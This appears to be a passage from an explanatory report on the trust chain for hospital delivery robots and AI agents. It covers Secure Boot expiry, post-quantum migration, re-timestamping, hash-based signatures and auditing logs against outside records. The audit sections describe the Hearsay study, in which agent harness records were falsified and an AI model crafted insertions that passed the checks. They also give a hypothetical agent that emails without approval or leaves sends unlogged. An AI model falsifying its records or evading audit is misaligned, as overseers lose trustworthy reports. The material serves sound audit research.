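Windows computers went through a similar change in the same year, but Microsoft responded in the opposite way to machines that weren't ready. Secure Boot, which refuses to start unsigned software, has relied since 2011 on a set of Microsoft certificates. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists their expiry dates. The certificate that authorises changes to the lists of allowed and forbidden start-up software expired on 24 June 2026. The one for other companies' start-up software expired on 27 June, and the one for Windows' own boot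 loader on 19 October.

A computer without the 2023 replacement certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), such a computer can no longer receive new protections for the start-up process. If researchers later find a security flaw in an old boot loader, Microsoft can add that boot loader to the forbidden list, but the computer won't receive the updated list. An attacker could then use the old boot loader for a rollback attack.

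A resolver whose owner missed a replacement key fails within days and somebody complains, whereas a computer whose owner missed one shows no obvious fault, and its protection gets worse with each new vulnerability that Microsoft can't fix.

Each choice has a practical reason. A false DNS answer can send someone to an impostor's website, and most users can change to another resolver in a minute. Someone whose computer won't start has no such alternative and may not be able to install the missing certificate easily. With both choices, people may also be tempted to turn the protection off. Disabling DNSSEC makes the failed websites work again, and Microsoft has to warn people not to disable Secure Boot to get around the expiry.

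The robot should borrow from both. If it misses a change of root key, it should refuse updates and continue its deliveries, as it does when an update file expires. But it then can't receive software fixes either, so the hospital might let it run this way for 90 days and then park it until a technician has fixed it.

### The announcements of December 2026

Replacing a key does not help if the algorithm is becoming insecure. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA acted because of quantum computers and also because AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems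 now in use.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat but researchers expect the attacks to improve, and that the NSA wants operators to be able to change algorithms quickly. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms, has a deadline approaching on 1 January. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the guidance the same day it came out, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

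Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They chose not to disclose the names of the algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of their discoveries.

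The hospital therefore can't find out whether its own signatures are affected. But it can list everywhere it uses an algorithm that isn't in the post-quantum standards, including the robots' root keys, the approvers' keys, the log's checkpoints, the security chips' attestation keys and the encrypted log entries.

According to the statement, the weaknesses "have always existed", so a signature from 2015 is no safer than one from last week. Someone else may also have found the same weakness earlier without telling anyone.

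### How a broken algorithm rewrites history

Suppose the approvers sign their update records with algorithm A, and a few years later people learn to forge A's signatures. New updates are at risk until the hospital stops accepting A, and everything already signed with A is at risk too.

Anyone can now write an update record for a filter with no speed limit, date it 2027 and add valid signatures from the chief engineer and the safety officer. Also, if the chief engineer did approve a dangerous filter in 2027, the engineer can now claim that someone forged the signature, and nobody can disprove this from the signature alone.

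The log resists this better than a standalone file because its entries depend on hashes as well as signatures. If the insurer kept its own copy of a checkpoint from 2027, it still knows what the log contained then. But it can no longer prove to a court that the operator signed the checkpoint, since the insurer could have forged the signature itself. The court would have to compare the insurer's copy with those of the regulator and the manufacturer.

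### Stamping old records again in time

A newer signature can protect old ones if it is added while they are still secure. A timestamp, which is a signed statement that some data existed on a certain date, can do this. An outside service can use a newer algorithm, B, to timestamp a hash of the update record together with its signatures made with an older algorithm, A. If A is broken later, the timestamp still shows that the signatures existed when nobody could forge them, so they must be genuine. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, specifies a format for chains of such timestamps.

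Here is an invented timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Two approvers sign an update record with A |
| 14 April 2030 | Researchers publish a partial attack on A |
| 10 June 2030 | An outside service stamps all the old records and signatures with B |
| 1 September 2030 | The robots stop accepting new signatures made with A |
| 20 May 2032 | Researchers publish a program that forges A's signatures |
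| 3 February 2034 | In a lawsuit, someone produces a second record dated 1 March 2027 |
| 5 October 2038 | The service stamps the 2030 stamp again with a third algorithm, C, because B is weakening |

In 2034 both records have valid A signatures. The genuine one is covered by a stamp from 2030. The court should reject the other because it has no stamp from before May 2032. If the hospital had waited until 10 June 2032 to stamp the genuine record, it would have been three weeks too late, because the stamp would show only that the record existed in June 2032, when anyone could have made it.

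In general, let $t_0$ be the date of the original signature, $t_1, t_2, \dots$ the dates of the later stamps, and $f_i$ the date when someone first becomes able to forge signature or stamp number $i$. The record keeps its value if

$$t_{i+1} < f_i \quad \text{for every stamp that has had a successor,}$$

and the newest stamp still holds. This is the same induction as for the rest of the chain, and one late stamp breaks it for good.

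Nobody knows $f_i$ in advance, and the public may learn of it late. The two AI companies made their discoveries some time before they announced them. The hospital should therefore stamp its records when the first credible doubt appears rather than wait for a working attack. This takes almost no work, because the service has to stamp only the root of a Merkle tree.

Replacing a weakening hash function takes more work. If someone can find a different record with the same hash as a genuine one, the old stamp is valid for both. RFC 4998 therefore requires the owner to rehash the records themselves with a new function, together with all the earlier stamps, and then stamp the result. At 500 megabytes a second, an ordinary computer would take a little over five minutes to rehash ten years of the robot's log, about 160 gigabytes. The hospital can do this only if it still has the entries and not just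 their hashes.

Stamping can't protect secrecy. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. If someone copies the hospital's encrypted log entries today and the encryption fails in 2032, they can read the entries then, whatever the hospital has done since. This also weakens the promise of erasure, because the hospital can delete only its own copy.

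### Signatures made only from hashes

The hospital needs a root key algorithm that is likely to last as long as the robot. One family of post-quantum signatures relies only on a hash function, which the chain needs anyway for its measurements and logs.

The simplest hash-based signature scheme is Leslie Lamport's, from the 1970s. The signer makes two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits in a hash, one for "0" and one for "1", and publishes the hashes of all 512 numbers. To sign a release, the signer computes its hash and, for each bit, reveals the secret number for that bit's value. Anyone can hash the 256 revealed numbers and compare the results with the published list. To sign a different release, a forger would need secret numbers that the signer has never revealed.

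Each key is safe for only one signature, because every additional signature reveals more of its secret numbers. After five signatures with the same key, a forger knows both secret numbers for all but about 16 of the 256 bits. The forger can then change some harmless text in a malicious release until the remaining 16 bits match, which takes about 65,000 tries.

A Merkle tree fixes this by combining many one-time keys. If the tree has 1,024 keys as leaves, the robot has to store only its 32-byte root. Each signature then contains the one-time signature, the unrevealed half of that key's published list and the 10 hashes that connect the key to the root. The total is about 16.7 kilobytes, which is large compared with the 64 bytes of a common elliptic-curve signature but adds little to a release of many megabytes. At one update a week, 1,024 signatures would last almost 20 years.

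CNSA 2.0 includes two more compact designs of this type, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. Both are unsafe if the signer uses a leaf twice. If staff restore the signing computer from last month's backup, its count of used leaves also goes back a month. The count therefore belongs in a hardware counter, like the robot's release number. NIST's SLH-DSA doesn't need a count, but its signatures are at least 7.9 kilobytes.

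### Signing with two algorithms at once

During a change of algorithm, some devices support only the old one, so the signer has to use both for a while. ICANN plans to do this when it moves the DNS root from RSA, which the root has used since 2010, to ECDSA, which makes shorter signatures. Neither is a post-quantum algorithm. Preparations start in 2027, and both root keys will be present for about two years.

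Even this modest change is complicated. ICANN will publish the ECDSA signatures a full quarter before the matching keys. Otherwise, a resolver might receive the new key while still holding older answers without ECDSA signatures, and reject those answers. Two sets of signatures also make replies longer. To keep nearly all replies within 1,232 bytes and avoid a slower connection, ICANN will shorten the RSA key that signs everyday data from 2,048 to 1,536 bits.

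Several commenters objected that the shorter key is weaker. ICANN agrees, but replies that each such key is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short for an attack with current capabilities. ICANN made this argument in May 2026, on the assumption that attacks would not get much faster. A post-quantum signature would be much harder to fit, because the smallest in NIST's lattice-based standard takes 2,420 bytes, nearly twice the limit.

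Signing a release with two algorithms adds protection only if the robot requires both signatures to be valid. Suppose each algorithm has a 5% chance of failing during the robot's life, independently of the other. If the robot accepts either signature, an attacker can forge a release once either algorithm fails, which has a 9.75% chance of happening. If the robot requires both, the chance is 0.25%. Independence is more plausible here than it was for proof checkers, because the new standards rely on different mathematics. Still, both signatures usually cover the same hash of the release, so a broken hash function would defeat both.

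DNS resolvers should accept either signature, because rejecting answers from a zone that is changing algorithms would cause outages. The hospital has only twelve robots, so it can be stricter. It can send one last update signed only with the old algorithm, which installs the new root key and a rule requiring both signatures from then on. That update has to reach every robot before the old algorithm is broken, for the same reason that a key rollover needs an old key that is still secure.

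### When nobody can change the root key

Some devices can't accept a new root key because the factory burned the original key's hash into the processor or wrote the checking program into read-only memory. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA also warns that some equipment people buy today may be impossible to secure.

Suppose the robot's processor accepts any bootloader signed with A and can't be updated to use another algorithm. The hospital can install a bootloader that checks the rest of the software with a hash-based signature. This helps against an attacker who can replace only the software that loads after the bootloader. But once A fails, an attacker who can write to the robot's storage can sign a different bootloader, and the processor will start it. Measured boot would normally reveal the change, but if the security chip also signs its reports with A, the attacker can forge those too.

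The remaining protections are physical. The hospital can seal the robot's ports, take it off the network and have a technician compare its storage with a known hash. It should also set a date for retiring the robot, well before anyone is likely to forge A's signatures.

Before buying the robot, the hospital should ask the maker which algorithm checks the first stage of start-up, whether the processor has room for a second root key, and whether that key can use a different algorithm. Finding out after the purchase is far more expensive. If the maker can't change the root, the hospital should insist on a hash-based one and plan to keep the robot only as long as the hospital trusts that hash function.

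## Auditing a chain from outside

Suppose the hospital's insurer sends an auditor to judge the robots' chain. The auditor did not help build it, and the hospital supplies most of the evidence. Anything the auditor accepts on the hospital's word becomes part of the trusted base, so the audit should start from evidence that the hospital could not have changed.

### Six checks in order

1. Obtain the root from someone other than the hospital. The auditor needs the hashes of the root keys, the first release and the proof checker, perhaps from the manufacturer or from a witness to the key ceremony. If the hospital supplies them, it could supply an invented chain that passes every later check made against them.
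2. Verify the latest checkpoint. It needs the operator's signature, enough witnesses' signatures and a recent date.
3. Test that checkpoint against an earlier one, preferably one that the insurer has kept itself. A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown in the meantime.
4. Follow every update record from the first version to the one now running. Each record must start from the release that the previous record installed, with signatures from keys that were valid at the time. An inclusion proof can't show that there are no other update records, so the auditor needs the whole log. An ordinary computer can hash a year of entries in about half a minute.
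5. Recheck the proofs on the auditor's own computer. This means rebuilding each release from source, running the checker named in the record, and then running a current version in which developers have fixed the known bugs. The auditor should also read the specification, because a sound checker accepted the filter that let the robot reverse at 3 metres per second.
6. Compare the log with a record that the robots and their operators don't write. The hospital's lifts, for example, might record every call from a robot. The auditor should look for lift calls that are missing from the log, and for logged lift journeys that are missing from the lifts' records.

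The order of the checks matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. A consistency proof between two checkpoints is worthless if an impostor signed both. Only comparison with an outside record can reveal an event that nobody logged.

### What makes a claim checkable

The auditor also needs a precise statement to test. "Our robots are safe" won't do, because no set of records would settle it. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

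- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Zhao adapted this from accountancy. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, before checking a statement, an accountant considers whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence is obtainable. Agreeing on the rule first also prevents either side from choosing one that suits the evidence.

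For a claim that every action met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period.
- *Supported* means that the evidence shows the records captured every action the claim covers, and that each action met the policy.
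- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

One bad action is enough to contradict a claim, but a thousand good ones don't support it if there may have been others.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to the claim that all emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email goes out. An authorization server logs each approval as a grant. The agent keeps its own log, and a mail gateway logs every delivery.

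- **State A.** The auditor has only the agent's settings, which allow emails to any address and include an approval step. The claim is undecidable because settings don't show what the agent sent.
- **State B.** For one email, all three records agree. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment. This email met the policy, but the auditor still has to match all the others.
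- **State C.** For another email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's log contains no grant. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim.
- **State D.** The firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. An email from that hour has no grant in any surviving record, but there may have been one in the lost hour. The verdict for this email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate fault.
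- **State E.** The agent's log has valid hashes and signatures and contains three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. This email is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

An auditor could most easily misjudge state C, because a confirmation looks like an approval. But the agent's own software wrote the confirmation, and the policy requires a grant from the server. The robot's update records meet this standard because the approvers sign every field, including the release's hash. Neither kind of approval shows that the person understood what they were approving.

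Zhao has not tested the method on real records. A test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the evidence, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Why valid hashes don't show completeness

State E is an example of a general limit that Zhao proves. Zhao assumes that the audited party writes and signs its own log and can omit actions, and that independent parties, such as mail gateway operators, accurately record whatever passes through their systems.

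1. Take any history $w$ in which every action met the policy.
2. Let $w'$ be the same history with one extra action that broke the policy and that the audited party never recorded.
3. The log has the same entries in both histories, so its hashes and signatures are the same, and so are any checkpoints that outsiders hold.
4. A rule that reads only this evidence must give the same verdict for both.
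5. "Supported" would be wrong for $w'$ and "contradicted" would be wrong for $w$, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an action that nobody recorded never received a number, and neither do more witnesses, who see only checkpoints.

The argument fails if some independent record would differ between $w$ and $w'$. A mail gateway provides such a record if every email has to pass through it. If the agent can send email another way, the argument applies again. Zhao's conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a "supported" verdict.

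Zhao also assumes that the audited party never records an action that didn't happen. That is reasonable for entries that count against whoever wrote them, but in general a log can include made-up actions as well as omit real ones.

### The test with 28 false records

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested both kinds of falsehood on AI coding agents. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the AI model and its tools and writes the record of the run. The researchers added a hash chain to the record of a harness called aider, then made aider falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

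The researchers also kept a log outside the harness, which recorded every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. They compared this log with aider's record in both directions. They counted a reply that appeared only in the outside log as an omission, and a sentence that appeared only in aider's record as an invention. The comparison found all 28.

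The hash chain was bound to fail this test, because aider computed the hashes from whatever it wrote. The outside log's perfect score isn't strong evidence either, since the researchers knew exactly what they had falsified. Two harder tests applied the comparison to one unfamiliar record at a time.

| Test | Falsified records found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
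| Another company's model, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The 1 in 115 figure makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers added some of the exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself after seeing these records. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37. The last row is therefore the best evidence that the method works.

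Dai and colleagues then gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert falsehoods that would pass. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record, because the rules checked only that the outside log contained the sentence. A stricter rule that let each logged item match only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The robots' auditor would need the same rule, or someone could fake a delivery by copying the record of a real one.

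Reading the record carefully is a poor substitute for a second log. One AI model flagged 49% of altered records as altered, but also flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. The unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected some of the model's replies, for instance when they contained several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with one model.

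A second log can repeat a falsehood in the first if both get their information from the same source. In a further experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The log of messages contained the same false result. The log of programs exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it held the test program's own exit code. For the robots, a lift's record of a call is better evidence than a server's copy of the robot's messages, which would repeat any false entry.

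The study covered only five harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, and the 28 runs all used one harness. The method works only if the harness can't alter the outside log or bypass it to reach the model. An operator who controls both logs could falsify both. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside log exactly.

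Few organisations could pass such an audit today. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Were the robots' March updates approved first?

Suppose the hospital says that "every update in March was approved before it ran". The auditor and the hospital first agree on the four elements.

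- **Policy.** Version 2 of the update policy requires two of the three approvers to sign an update record, and witnesses to sign a checkpoint that covers it, before any robot starts the release. An approver could backdate a signature, so the witnesses' date is the one that counts.
- **Actions and period.** The claim covers every start of a new release on any of the twelve robots from 1 to 31 March.
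- **Records and writers.** The hospital writes the update log, and the witnesses date its checkpoints. The insurer runs its own verifier, which requests an attestation report from every robot every 20 minutes and stores the reports.
- **Decision rule.** The claim is contradicted if a report shows a release that had no witnessed approval when it started. It is supported if the reports account for every start and each new release had its approval first. Otherwise it is undecidable.

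A report shows what a robot is running at that moment, but not when the robot started running it. The auditor therefore checks that the approval came before the last report of the old release. A robot could also run an unapproved release between two reports and then return to the approved one. The auditor can detect this from the TPM's restart count, which each signed report includes. If the count has risen by one between the two reports, the robot restarted only once, and the later report shows which release it started.

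| Robots | Approval witnessed | Last report before the restart | First report after it | Restarts between them | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 2 March, 16:00 | 3 March, 05:40, release 13 | 3 March, 06:00, release 14 | 1 | Approved first |
| 1 to 12 | 16 March, 15:00 | 17 March, 05:40, release 14 | 17 March, 06:00, release 15 | 1 | Approved first |
| 7 | No new approval | 24 March, 02:00, release 15 | 24 March, 02:20, release 15 | 2 | Unresolved |

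No other restarts occurred in March. The verdict is undecidable because a report from robot 7 between its two restarts on 24 March is missing. According to an entry in the robot's own log, a technician changed the battery and had to restart twice. That may well be true, but someone who had briefly run a test build could have written the same entry.

The verdict could change if the insurer finds a report from 02:09. The claim is supported if that report shows release 15, and contradicted if it shows a release with no update record. The hospital can't support the claim with a signed approval kept outside the witnessed log, because only approvals in that log count under the policy. To avoid such gaps in future, the robots should send a report at every start as well as every 20 minutes.

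Even a "supported" verdict would depend on the robots' security chips, and it would show only that people had approved the updates, not that the updates were safe.

### What European law requires of logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the EU AI Act's main logging rule, which is that high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and monitor its operation. Under Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

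These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

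Article 12 sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't specify a format, require hashes or signatures, or call for a second record written by someone other than the operator. The article itself therefore doesn't rule out a plain text file that the operator can edit.

The robot falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These will cover only AI that serves as a safety component or is itself a machine in the high-risk class, so they may not apply to the robot. Its speed filter has a safety function but is an ordinary program, not AI. Its planner is AI, but the European Union no longer counts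 AI as a safety component if its only purpose is automation or efficiency. A regulator might still count the planner as a safety component, since it also chooses the robot's speed.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 (van der Zwaan, 2026), already contains more useful rules. It requires a machine to identify its installed safety software at any time and to collect evidence of any change to that software, legitimate or not. A log of uploaded safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Some self-evolving machines must also keep data about their safety decisions for one year.

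These rules would help with the March claim, but they require neither a record of who approved an update nor an outside copy of the log. Both kinds of log serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so the insurer would need a right of access in its contract with the hospital. The contract should also set a longer retention period, since the hospital could have lawfully deleted the decision data by the time an investigator arrives two years after an accident.

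### Adopted and individual draft standards

Technical standards could settle some of these details. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several more drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its author replaces it. An individual proposal's filename normally begins with "draft-" and the author's name. If a working group adopts the draft as its own project, the filename begins with "draft-ietf-", but the draft still isn't a standard.

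The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) is an adopted draft. It began as a personal draft, according to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, and the IETF's WIMSE working group released its own first version in September 2026. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records and doesn't accept a confirmation in an agent's own interface as sufficient authorization. However, Zhao points out that the minimum fields for these records include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. An auditor with only those fields couldn't tell whether the approval was for the email the agent sent.

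The other drafts are individual proposals, and some separate the log's writer from the agent. In *AGTP-LOG* (IETF website, 2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so the agent can't forge them. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the records to an independent custodian, but that version expired on 15 October 2026. Another proposal on the IETF's website would link each action to the user's intent and to the chain of permissions behind it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a common format with a hash chain and optional signatures.

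Stone (2026), in the draft *AIVS*, proposes a single file that contains an agent's log, a public key and a program that verifies the log. Stone lists completeness among the things such a file proves, but concedes that an agent in control of its own logging can build a false chain from the start. Each entry's hash covers the tool's name and the time, but not the tool's inputs or outputs, so someone could change a recorded speed from 1.3 to 0.9 metres per second and the chain would still verify. A dishonest sender could also include a verification program that always reports success. An auditor should get the key and the verification program from a separate source.
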